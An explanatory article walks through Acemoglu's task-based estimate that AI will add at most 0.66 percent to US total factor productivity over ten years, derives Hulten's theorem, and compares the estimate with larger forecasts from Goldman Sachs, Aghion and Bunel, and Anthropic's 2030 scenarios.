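# Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" and its estimate of modest growth

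## From savings on single tasks to the growth of the whole economy

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) estimated that artificial intelligence would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. A year earlier, in the Goldman Sachs report *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues forecast that AI would add almost 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade once businesses had widely adopted it. The two forecasts are very far apart, although both start from what AI can do in single tasks and work up to the whole economy.

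Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, circulated a first draft in April 2024 with a ceiling of 0.71 percent. He lowered it to 0.66 percent in May, when the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organisation that issues economists' papers before journal publication, released the text as working paper 32487. The journal *Economic Policy* published the article online later in 2024 and in its 2025 volume, so the paper goes by both dates. The 2025 version keeps the 0.66 percent figure.

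### What the 0.66 percent measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. It can grow because people work more hours, because they have more capital (machines, buildings, software), or because the same hours and capital produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, measures the last of these. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it rises both when TFP rises and when workers get more capital.

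If a bakery owner buys another oven and the same staff bake 10 percent more loaves, labour productivity rises by 10 percent. TFP rises by less, perhaps not at all, because the extra oven is an extra input. If the bakers instead find a better way to use their existing ovens and bake 10 percent more, both measures rise by 10 percent.

The gap between labour productivity growth and TFP growth is wide in official statistics. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour productivity in US private business outside farming rose 2.2 percent in 2025. Of that, 0.8 points came from TFP, 0.9 from more capital per hour, and 0.4 from changes in the make-up of the workforce (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). So a forecast of labour productivity growth will usually be higher than a forecast of TFP growth, even when the forecasters agree about the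 technology. The Goldman Sachs figure is for labour productivity and Acemoglu's is for TFP, which explains some of the difference between them, but not much.

A more common mistake is to confuse a total with a yearly rate. If AI added 1.5 percent to output in total over ten years, the economy would end up 1.5 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, whereas adding 1.5 percent every year for ten years would make it about 16 percent larger, because each year's gain builds on the earlier ones.

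Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is the total gain in TFP over ten years, or roughly 0.066 percent a year (Acemoglu prints 0.064). It comes on top of whatever growth would have happened without the current wave of AI. Acemoglu calls the effect "non-trivial but modest", and it is modest compared with ordinary TFP growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average TFP growth in private nonfarm business at 0.9 percent a year from 1987 to 2025, a pace that produces a 0.66 percent gain in about nine months.

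### An economy made of tasks

The estimate rests on a model that Acemoglu developed over several years with the economist Pascual Restrepo. The model treats the economy's output as a combination of many tasks, such as drafting a report, that either a person or a machine can do. For each task, firms choose labour or capital, whichever is cheaper.

"Cheaper" here means a lower cost per unit of work done. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and sorts 60 documents an hour costs 50 cents a document. The firm will automate the task if software can sort them for 10 cents each, but not if the software costs 60 cents a document including installation and supervision, even if it sorts better than any clerk. In this model, firms automate a task only when a machine can do it at a lower cost than a worker.

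Now line up all tasks in order, from those where machines have the greatest advantage over people to those where people have the greatest advantage over machines. Somewhere along the line is a dividing point. Capital does everything on one side of it, and labour does everything on the other. Acemoglu distinguishes four things that AI could do to this picture:

- **Automation.** The dividing point moves, and capital takes over tasks that people used to do.
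- **Task complementarity.** People keep a task but do it more productively, because AI gives them better information or handles some of the steps.
- **Deepening of automation.** Machines get better or cheaper at tasks they already do, such as automated stock control.
- **New tasks.** AI makes possible work that nobody did before.

The 0.66 percent estimate covers only automation and task complementarity. Acemoglu leaves out deepening because, he argues, the tasks AI affects are not the ones that robots and older software took over. He discusses new tasks separately, partly because some of them, such as producing deepfakes, may do harm. He also leaves out faster scientific progress. He does not deny that AI could have revolutionary effects there, but he judges advances on that scale unlikely within ten years. He did not derive this judgement from the model.

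How the tasks combine is the remaining piece. In the paper's notation,

Y = B · [ ∫ y(z)^((σ−1)/σ) dz ]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, y(z) is the amount of task z, and B is a general level of productivity. The important symbol is σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily the economy replaces one task's output with another's. When σ is below 1, tasks that do not improve hold back the whole, much as a restaurant with a faster kitchen gains little if it has no more tables. Acemoglu sets σ at about 0.5, following an estimate by the economist Anders Humlum. That number has a large influence on the paper's results about wages. On the 0.66 percent it has none at all, which may seem odd for a figure about the whole economy. The reason is Hulten's theorem.

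### Hulten's theorem, step by step

Charles Hulten's *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978) shows how productivity gains in separate industries add up to a gain for the whole economy. If we apply his result to tasks, a small productivity gain in one task raises TFP by that gain times the task's share of GDP.

The derivation is short. Write p(z) for the price of task z and y(z) for its amount. GDP is the sum of all task outputs at their prices:

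Y = Σ p(z) · y(z)

Let AI make some tasks slightly more productive while the country's labour and capital stay as they were. Valued at the prices that held before the change, the extra output is

dY = Σ p(z) · dy(z)

Divide both sides by Y, then multiply and divide each term on the right by y(z):

dY/Y = Σ [ p(z) · y(z) / Y ] · [ dy(z) / y(z) ]

The first bracket is task z's share of GDP, and the second is the percentage rise in the task's output. With unchanged inputs, that rise is the task's productivity gain, or equivalently the percentage fall in its cost. Since neither labour nor capital has grown, all GDP growth is growth in TFP.

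If AI affects only some tasks, every other term in the sum is zero, and what remains is one multiplication:

growth in TFP = average cost saving × GDP share of the affected tasks

Acemoglu gets his estimate by multiplying a cost saving of 14.4 percent by the tasks' share of GDP, 4.6 percent. The saving is in the total cost of the tasks, not in labour cost alone.

When drafting becomes cheaper, firms move staff to other work, prices shift, and customers buy more of some things and less of others. These shifts change the amounts y(z), and the final formula leaves those changes out, which is a gap in the derivation as it stands.

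When AI improves a task only slightly, the gain from moving workers and capital into that task is small enough to ignore, because a competitive market has already put them where they earn most. The last hour of work is therefore worth the same in every task. If that hour is worth $50 and AI makes drafting 2 percent more productive, an hour of drafting becomes worth $51. The direct gain is a dollar on every hour that people already spend drafting. Moving an hour into drafting from elsewhere also gains at most a dollar, but a change this small will move only a few hours. If 2 percent of the hours move, the gain from moving them is at most 2 percent of 2 percent, or 0.04 percent. Halving the original improvement halves the direct gain but reduces the gain from reallocation to about a quarter.

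Economists call the general principle the envelope theorem. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, use it to derive Hulten's theorem almost immediately, and they show why the result is surprising. Walmart and US electricity production each have sales of roughly 4 percent of GDP, so by Hulten's theorem an equal productivity change in either has the same effect on the economy, regardless of who buys from whom or how easily customers could do without either one.

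Hulten's weights differ slightly from Acemoglu's. Hulten studied industries that sell to one another and weighted each by its total sales divided by GDP. Those weights can add up to more than 1, because a gain in steelmaking also makes more steel available to the car industry. In Acemoglu's model, tasks contribute directly to final output, so their shares add up to 1.

### A worked example

If AI cuts the total cost of tasks worth 10 percent of GDP by 20 percent, the theorem gives 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so TFP rises by about 2 percent. In an economy with an output of $100, the cost of those tasks falls from $10 to $8, which frees $2 worth of labour and capital to produce something else.

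The figure is approximate because the exact rise in output depends on how the economy uses what it has saved. If it keeps all tasks in their old proportions (an elasticity of zero), output rises by 2.04 percent. With Acemoglu's elasticity of 0.5 the rise is 2.15 percent, and with an elasticity of 1 it is 2.26 percent. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty about which tasks AI will affect.

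The example also shows that even a major technological advance can produce a modest gain under the formula. A 20 percent saving on a tenth of the economy raises TFP by 2 percent, once. Growth of 1.5 percent a year compounds to about 16 percent over a decade. To produce that gain, AI would have to cut costs by, for example, 40 percent across tasks worth 40 percent of GDP. Anyone who accepts the theorem and expects that much TFP growth from AI has to identify tasks and savings on that scale.

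### The conditions

The theorem holds under four conditions, and each has a definite job in the derivation.

Markets must be competitive for prices to equal the value of an extra unit of each task, and for labour and capital to already be in their best uses. If a monopolist holds a price far above cost, too few resources go into that activity, and moving more into it brings a gain that is no longer negligible.

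Production must also have constant returns to scale, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. Payments to labour and capital then equal the full value of what a firm sells, and resources that AI frees in one place are as productive as before when used elsewhere.

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes because it is a first-order approximation, which follows the slope of a curve at the starting point and ignores the bend. The percentage fall in cost also matches the percentage gain in productivity only when the change is small. A 2 percent fall in cost is almost exactly a 2 percent gain in productivity, but a 20 percent fall in cost is a 25 percent gain, since each unit of input now yields 1/0.8 times as much. For very large savings, the approximation can be far off. If costs in the worked example fell by 90 percent, the formula would give 9 percent, while the exact answer would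 range from about 10 percent at an elasticity of zero to about 26 percent at an elasticity of 1.

Finally, the theorem takes the stock of capital as given. This does no harm to an estimate of TFP, which by definition leaves out the contribution of extra capital. It matters for GDP, because a more productive economy usually invests more. Acemoglu handles this with a second formula:

growth in GDP = growth in TFP + capital's share of GDP × growth in capital

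If capital's share is 0.4 and capital grows in step with output, a 2 percent rise in TFP raises GDP by 2/(1 − 0.4), or about 3.3 percent. Hulten reports that productivity change explained 34 percent of US output growth between 1948 and 1966 under the usual accounting, but nearly 64 percent when the capital growth it caused was included. But not all of the extra GDP makes people better off, because investment comes out of consumption. If capital grows faster than output, GDP overstates the gain in welfare.

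Critics dispute some of the four assumptions more than others. Those who think AI could bring explosive growth, with world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, reject the assumptions that changes are small and that capital is given. Some also reject constant returns, arguing that a new idea can be used everywhere at no extra cost. Forecasters such as those at Goldman Sachs have less reason to dispute the theorem. They disagree with Acemoglu mostly about how many tasks AI will change, how soon, and how much it will save on each.

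## How Acemoglu reaches 0.66 percent in ten years

The formula needs two numbers, the affected tasks' share of GDP and the average saving on them, and no statistical agency publishes either. Acemoglu pieced them together from other people's research: a rating of what AI can do, a study of when it pays, and two experiments on how much work it saves. He calls the results "back-of-the-envelope numbers". The calculation has four inputs:

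TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour share

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Multiplying the exposed share by the profitable share gives tasks worth 4.6 percent of the economy. Multiplying the labour cost saving by the labour share gives a saving of 14.4 percent on the total cost of those tasks.

### Exposed share: 20 percent

The exposed share is the share of tasks, weighted by pay, that AI could in principle do or speed up. Acemoglu calculates it from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues assessed the tasks listed for each occupation in a US government catalogue. He uses their most detailed measure, for which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 rated how much of each task AI could do. He sets the rating to zero for tasks where AI could do half of the work or less, averages the ratings within each occupation, and weights each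 occupation by its share of US wages. The result is 20 percent.

The ratings are judgements about what should be possible, and nobody tested them task by task. They are generous in that they count computer vision, as well as software that developers had not yet built on top of language models, so Acemoglu applies the result to AI as a whole and not just to chatbots. But the cut-off at one half is strict. If AI can do a third of a task, that task adds nothing to the exposed share, even if the help would save workers a lot of time.

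Eloundou and colleagues also don't say when any of this will happen, or whether it will be worth the money.

### Profitable share: 23 percent

Acemoglu draws on *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), in which Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision (software that interprets images). They asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running it, and compared that cost with the wages it would save.

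Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery where five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save the owner around $14,000 a year in wages, far less than the system would cost. They found that only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks go to work that would be cheaper to automate.

Acemoglu applies this 23 percent to every exposed task, including writing, bookkeeping and programming. This is the least secure step in the calculation. A vision system often has to be trained for one buyer's use, while an office can rent a ready-made language model for a monthly fee, so the profitable share could well be higher for office work.

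A task can be unprofitable to automate even when the software subscription is cheap, because somebody has to connect the software to the firm's records, check its output and deal with its mistakes. Acemoglu made this argument in an interview reported by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. If the software is only slightly better or cheaper than the worker, these costs can cancel out the gain, however many firms adopt it.

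### Cost saving: 27 percent of labour cost

The 27 percent is the average of two results. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing assignments, such as press releases and short reports, to 453 college-educated professionals and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that was introducing in stages an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents who had the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour.

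The two figures measure slightly different things. Resolving 14 percent more problems per hour lowers the labour cost of each problem by about 12 percent, so a consistent average would be 26 percent. This correction lowers the final estimate by only 0.02 percentage points. Acemoglu also subtracts nothing for the price of the AI, but this matters little as long as that price stays low compared with wages.

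AI saves workers' time, but a firm also pays for buildings, equipment and software, and nothing in the experiments suggests those costs will fall. So Acemoglu multiplies the 27 percent by the labour share of costs. In the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator based on his formula, the labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI, is 53.5 percent. If a task costs $100 and $53.50 is wages, a 27 percent saving on wages cuts the cost by $14.45.

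The same multiplication in a different order shows why the answer is so small. Wages make up 53.5 percent of the economy, and a fifth of them, or 10.7 percent of GDP, pay for tasks exposed to AI. AI will be profitable in 23 percent of those tasks, whose wages total about 2.5 percent of GDP. Saving 27 percent of those wages gives 0.66 percent of GDP. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States, this is about $200 billion a year.

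### How far the answer moves

Acemoglu tests two changes to his inputs. The first is to include a trial by Peng and colleagues (2023), in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a set programming job in 56 percent less time than those without it. He leaves this result out of his main estimate because he thinks gains that large are unlikely to apply broadly. Including it raises the average labour saving from 27 to about 37 percent, and the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent. The second change is to assume that the chips that run AI become cheaper, which makes more tasks worth automating. Raising the profitable share to 30 percent also gives a TFP gain of about 0.9 percent.

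Making both changes together gives 1.2 percent. Even if we assume that AI will be profitable in every exposed task, which removes the doubtful 23 percent, the gain is 0.20 × 0.144, or 2.9 percent over the decade. That is still less than 0.3 percentage points a year.

The best argument for Acemoglu's conclusion is that his formula multiplies fractions, so an economist who forecasts a gain of 1.5 percent a year has to raise several of them a lot at the same time. This argument doesn't depend on the exact value of any input. Some economists do raise several, and give reasons for each change. But within this framework, a few impressive experiments aren't enough to justify forecasting a large gain for the whole economy.

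### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66 percent is too high, because the experiments tested AI on work that suits it. He divides tasks into two classes. An easy-to-learn task has a clear measure of success and a simple route to it. Confirming the identity of a customer who is locked out of an account is easy to learn because the answer is either right or wrong, and a short list of checks usually settles it.

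Hard-to-learn tasks lack these features. A doctor treating a persistent cough has to weigh the patient's history, other illnesses and many possible causes, and may never find out whether a different treatment would have worked better. Without a reliable record of what succeeded, an AI system learns mostly by imitating people who do the same work, so it has no obvious way to become much better than they are.

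The division doesn't depend on how difficult people find a task. A chess position may baffle most players, but the game has fixed rules and a clear result, so a computer can practise against itself millions of times.

Acemoglu sorted 4,089 tasks into the two classes and concluded that at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks are easy to learn. He keeps the 27 percent labour saving for those. For the hard ones he assumes about a quarter as much, or 7 percent. The average labour saving becomes

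0.73 × 27 + 0.27 × 7 = 21.6 percent

Multiplying the labour cost saving by the labour share gives a total cost saving of 11.6 percent. A saving of that size on 4.6 percent of the economy raises TFP by 0.53 percent.

No experiment supports the 7 percent figure for hard tasks, and Acemoglu describes his assumptions here as speculative, but the figure has little effect on the total. The total would be 0.48 percent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, and 0.66 percent if it saved as much on them as on easy ones. The distinction between easy and hard tasks matters more as a warning about the future, because if the easy tasks come first, early results will make later progress look simpler than it is.

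### From TFP to GDP

To get from TFP to GDP, Acemoglu needs an assumption about how much extra investment the gain will attract. He starts by assuming that the capital stock grows in proportion to the TFP gain, and he estimates that AI will add between 0.93 and 1.16 percent to GDP over the ten years. The formula from the previous section gives similar numbers if capital's share of GDP is 0.43. If capital grows by the same 0.66 percent as TFP, GDP rises by 0.66 + 0.43 × 0.66, or 0.94 percent. If capital grows as fast as GDP instead, the rise is 0.66/0.57, or 1.16 percent.

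He also considers a larger response, in which firms invest as heavily as they did after earlier waves of automation. That raises his upper limit for GDP growth to between 1.4 and 1.56 percent. With the lower TFP gain of 0.53 percent, which accounts for hard-to-learn tasks, the limit falls to 0.90 percent.

Acemoglu prefers the modest investment response because generative AI doesn't seem to require huge investments from the firms that use it. He sets aside spending by the companies that develop the models, which has since become very large. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes a sharp climb in investment in data centres and their chips. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody becomes more productive by using it. A jump in GDP during the boom therefore wouldn't refute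 Acemoglu's estimate of TFP growth.

### What "no more than" covers

Acemoglu calls 0.66 percent an upper bound, partly because of the bias towards easy tasks and partly because of timing. The exposure ratings have no dates, so the calculation assumes that firms will adopt AI in every profitable task, and get the full saving, within ten years. Firms rarely move that fast, because they have to retrain staff and change procedures, and some will wait to see how their competitors get on.

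The bound applies only to the two channels he counts, automation and help for workers who keep their tasks. It does not cover better machines in tasks already automated, new tasks, or faster science.

He has some evidence for leaving out the first of these. Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs with high exposure to AI tend to have low exposure to robots and to involve little routine manual work. If AI mostly affects work that earlier machines didn't, it will do less to improve those machines. The argument is weaker for software, since Acemoglu gives the example of an automated computer-security task that generative AI might perform better.

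Acemoglu says that new tasks, which in his framework include new ways of organising production as well as new kinds of work, could matter more. He leaves them out of the main estimate because he doubts that companies are developing AI for this purpose. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says that generative AI could bring larger gains if companies used it better, but that he doesn't see such uses as "the focus area of the industry". He wants AI tools that, for example, give biotechnologists new information, but he mostly sees tools that replace workers such as customer-service agents.

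Acemoglu omits science because he expects no large-scale advances there within the ten years, despite AI's successes in predicting how proteins fold and in finding new crystal structures. That judgement matters because those who expect explosive growth expect much of it to come from AI speeding up research, and an estimate that leaves this out can't show that they are wrong.

Besides deepfakes, Acemoglu's examples of harmful new tasks include manipulative advertising and AI-powered cyberattacks, all of which can add to GDP while making people worse off. To suggest the scale, he uses a study of social media by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), which found that people will pay to use Instagram and TikTok while others are on them but would prefer that nobody used them. Acemoglu takes the results to imply that each user brings in about $53 a month in revenue and loses about $19 worth of welfare.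 At that ratio, harmful activities that raised GDP by 2 percent would lower welfare by 0.72 percent. He calls the exercise very speculative, and social media may be a poor guide to what AI companies will sell, but GDP would be a flawed measure of welfare even if the exact figures were different.

### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu's estimates have changed little since 2024. In June 2026, Lichtenberg, the business editor of *Fortune*, reported that Acemoglu expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks and GDP rising by 1 or 1.5 percent. The wording is Lichtenberg's and the figures are rounded, but they are close to the 2024 results, with 0.55 nearer to the lower estimate of 0.53 than to 0.66. The MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, still listed his four original inputs in November and noted that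 estimates may change as research advances.

In July, Acemoglu signed an open letter that at first sight looks like a change of mind. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which announced the letter, lists more than 200 economists and AI researchers as signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support study and has long criticised Acemoglu's low forecasts, helped organise the letter.

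The letter makes only three short points, which Lichtenberg (2026) prints in full in *We are driving in the fog*. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy, larger than the Industrial Revolution". They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such a change and to steer AI so that it complements people.

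Because the statement says "may" and "could", people can sign it whether they think a transformation has one chance in twenty or is almost certain. When Acemoglu joined, he commented on the need to "redirect AI", which he has advocated for many years, and offered no new productivity figure.

Still, the letter is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "no more than 0.66 percent". If AI could transform the economy within ten years, TFP could rise by far more than that. The two positions are consistent if 0.66 percent is the most that AI of roughly the present kind will add through the two channels Acemoglu counts, and if much stronger AI is a possibility serious enough to prepare for. Neither the 2024 paper nor the letter gives a probability for much stronger AI.

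His later remarks support this reading. In an August interview (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*), he praised AI's advances in coding and mathematics and said that only people with their heads in the sand could still dismiss the models as parrots. He also said that the models need "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. Carollo and colleagues report that adoption is growing rapidly, but they too find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

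Coding and mathematics fit Acemoglu's division of tasks fairly well. Both give an AI system a clear measure of success, because a program passes or fails its tests and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A doctor with a coughing patient lacks such a measure. By this account, AI could progress rapidly in mathematics without progressing as fast in management or medicine. But AI has become very good at some of the work that research depends on, and Acemoglu left out AI's effect on growth through research.

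By October, Acemoglu was calling AI "potentially very important and transformative" in a series of questions that Gans (2026) collected, with his own replies, in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. In them, Acemoglu argued that decisions about the direction of such an important technology should not be left to experts and companies, but he did not estimate how much it would add to growth.

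## Larger forecasts from the same kind of calculation

Economists using Acemoglu's task-based method have forecast effects ten times as large as his. They assume that AI can help with more tasks, that firms will use it for a larger share of those tasks, or that it will save more time on each. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 bear on all three assumptions.

### Goldman Sachs: 1.5 points a year

Hatzius and colleagues based their 2023 forecast on the same government catalogue of occupations that lies behind Acemoglu's exposed share. The catalogue lists 39 kinds of work activity, and they judged that generative AI could take over 13 of them, up to level 4 on its seven-point scale of difficulty. They therefore assumed that AI could work out the interest cost of financing a new building, which is at level 4, but not analyse the cost of medical care in all US hospitals, which is at level 6. They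 also ruled out jobs that people do mostly outdoors or with their hands. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of US work.

They then sorted jobs by how much of the work AI could do. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the work, which make up 7 percent of US employment. They expected AI to help workers in another 63 percent of jobs and not to affect the remaining 30 percent. The productivity forecast adds the labour saved in the first group to the faster growth in the second, then adjusts for displaced workers, most of whom find new jobs that are slightly less productive.

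Most of the 1.5 points comes from people who keep their jobs. If AI displaced nobody, the forecast would fall only to 1.2 points. Hatzius and colleagues based their estimate for these workers on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where output per worker typically grew 2 to 3 points a year faster after adoption. This is weaker evidence than the experiments Acemoglu used, because firms that adopt a new technology early are often well managed and growing anyway, and the studies cover older software. Hatzius and colleagues also include no equivalent of the profitable share, so they assume that firms will find it worthwhile to use AI wherever it can do the work.

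Hatzius and colleagues extended the method to other countries and found an average boost of 1.4 points a year. From this they concluded that AI could eventually raise annual world GDP by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion. They don't show how they derived the 7 percent from the yearly boost, which would compound to about 15 percent over ten years.

Neither number is directly comparable with Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. Labour productivity includes the effect of extra capital, which TFP excludes. If capital grows as fast as output and its share is 0.43, as Acemoglu assumes, a gain of 1.5 points in labour productivity corresponds to about 0.86 points of TFP. That is still 13 times his 0.066 points a year.

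Acemoglu's ten-year period starts in 2024, while Goldman's starts when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. The electric motor and the personal computer reached that level of adoption about 20 years after the breakthrough. Hatzius and colleagues considered the timing so uncertain that they left the boost out of the bank's baseline forecasts. They estimated that it could range from 0.3 to 3.0 points, depending on how capable AI becomes and how fast it spreads.

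The ten years in Goldman's forecast have not started, by the bank's definition. Goldman found in March that fewer than 19 percent of US establishments had adopted AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day*).

### What Goldman's economists say now

Two of the economists behind the 2023 report, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, later gave a smaller forecast. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, they expect AI to have a measurable effect from 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to US GDP growth by 2034.

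Goldman Sachs analysts judged that AI contributed "basically zero" to US GDP growth in 2025 (Maruccia, 2026, *Goldman Sachs says AI's impact on the US economy was "basically zero"*). Ronnie Walker, a senior economist at the bank, wrote that it still found no "meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption at the economy-wide level" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). The same analysis found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses.

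Goldman nevertheless expects AI to raise productivity growth meaningfully over the next decade. In a July note described by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, its economist Elsie Peng explained the delay by looking at how computers affected US industries. She found that investment in computing slightly reduced productivity growth for four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in year 12, at roughly 0.6 points. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the PC's arrival in 1981, the gains from AI would begin around 2030 and peak around 2034.

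Peng's result supports the idea of a delay but weakens the case for the 2023 forecast. Hatzius and colleagues were reassured by the rise in productivity growth of about 1.5 points after the PC. If computing accounted for only 0.6 points at its peak, much of that rise had other causes. The comparison is rough, though, because the two figures come from different methods.

### The same formula with different inputs

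The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel offer a cleaner comparison because they kept Acemoglu's formula and changed only the numbers. In *AI and Growth* (2024), they estimate that AI will raise TFP by 0.68 percentage points a year, or 6.8 percent over ten years. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's 0.66 percent estimate changes if we replace one of his inputs with theirs and keep the others.

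| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **All four together** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |

No single change brings the estimate close to 6.8 percent. The exposed share matters most, since it triples, and the profitable share more than doubles. Together these two changes make the estimate 6.5 times as large. The larger saving on each task, which most experiments try to measure, makes it only 1.5 times as large. The change in the labour share hardly matters, and Aghion and Bunel didn't intend it, since they give 57 percent as Acemoglu's own value.

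Their reasons for the other three changes vary in strength, and the strongest is for changing the profitable share. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision at current costs, and keeping it fixed for ten years amounts to assuming that AI won't get cheaper. The same study projects that the share would reach about 50 percent within ten years if costs fell by about 22 percent a year, which was one estimate of the recent trend in computing, and about 80 percent if costs halved every year.

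To estimate the labour cost saving, Aghion and Bunel include the programming experiment that Acemoglu left out. They also use a 25 percent gain for customer-support agents instead of 14 percent, because the agents improved over their first months with the assistant. Averaging 56, 40 and 25 percent gives 40 percent.

The exposed share of 60 percent is harder to defend. It comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the human abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks they involve. Studies of tasks, including the one Acemoglu used, gave 18.5 to 20 percent. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that a share of tasks translates into the same share of GDP.

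Combining 60 percent exposure with a 40 percent saving is also a problem because the experiments behind the 40 percent tested writing, programming and customer support, where AI is strong. A definition of exposure broad enough to cover 60 percent of the economy must include a lot of work where AI helps less, so the average saving should fall as the exposed share rises. Aghion and Bunel instead raise both the exposed share and the saving. Their lowest and highest inputs give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, and they present this wide range as a result in its own right.

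Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate from history. If AI raises productivity as much as digital technology did in the United States, annual productivity growth would rise by 0.8 percentage points. If it raises productivity as much as electricity did in Europe, the increase would be 1.3 points. Neither of their methods counts AI's effect on research.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that develops the Claude models, published a third set of inputs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths from 2024 to the start of 2030, without assigning them probabilities.

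| Scenario | Tasks AI affects | Share of those tasks done with AI | Cost saving when AI is used | TFP gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% |

Korinek and colleagues express the cost saving as a logarithm, and the table shows it as a percentage. For a 55 percent fall in cost, they multiply by the equivalent log gain of 0.8. They use a labour share of 60 percent throughout.

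The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate in every input, but its gains arrive in six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the economy's work (0.5 × 0.6), the same share that Aghion and Bunel expect firms to find profitable. Its TFP gain is still about twice theirs because AI saves more on each task, and it comes sooner. The MIT Stone Center converts the results to yearly rates of 0.12 points for the modest scenario, 0.51 for the substantial and 2.10 for the extreme. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year is closest to the substantial scenario.

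The gains in GDP are larger, at 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent, mainly because higher returns attract more capital. Economists who read a draft, including Acemoglu, disagreed about which scenarios were realistic. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers thought the extreme scenario worked better as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

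### What AI can do, and where people use it

Acemoglu's exposed share depends on ratings by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Carollo and colleagues cite measurements by the research group METR that show new models completing longer and longer software tasks. As an example of AI speeding up research, they mention the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Both examples come from fields with many easy-to-learn tasks. But Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do more than half the work, and better models should bring many office tasks above that threshold.

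Actual use is a more direct guide. Korinek and colleagues draw on Massenkoff and McCrory's (2026) measure of the share of working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude at work. In late 2025 this share was 14 percent for the US economy, 22 percent in management, professional, sales and office jobs, and about 1 percent in all other jobs. The measure is conservative in some ways, because it covers one company's product, counts a task at half weight if AI only assists, and ignores tasks with little use. But significant use by some workers doesn't prove that AI could do most of the task for everyone.

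With 14 percent already in use, Acemoglu's 20 percent looks low as a limit for 2034. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent would cover almost all management, professional, sales and office work, which employs 62 percent of US workers. AI may reach that level within the decade, but nobody has yet measured use close to it.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms were more likely to use AI. But a firm counts as a user even if it has only bought one chatbot for the marketing team, just like a firm that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI. More than two-thirds of adopting firms use AI for just a few business functions, according to Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026).

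Some workers also avoid the tools they have. In an April survey of workers in 14 countries by the software company WalkMe, more than 54 percent said they had bypassed their employer's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. WalkMe makes its money helping companies get staff to use software, so it has an interest in this finding.

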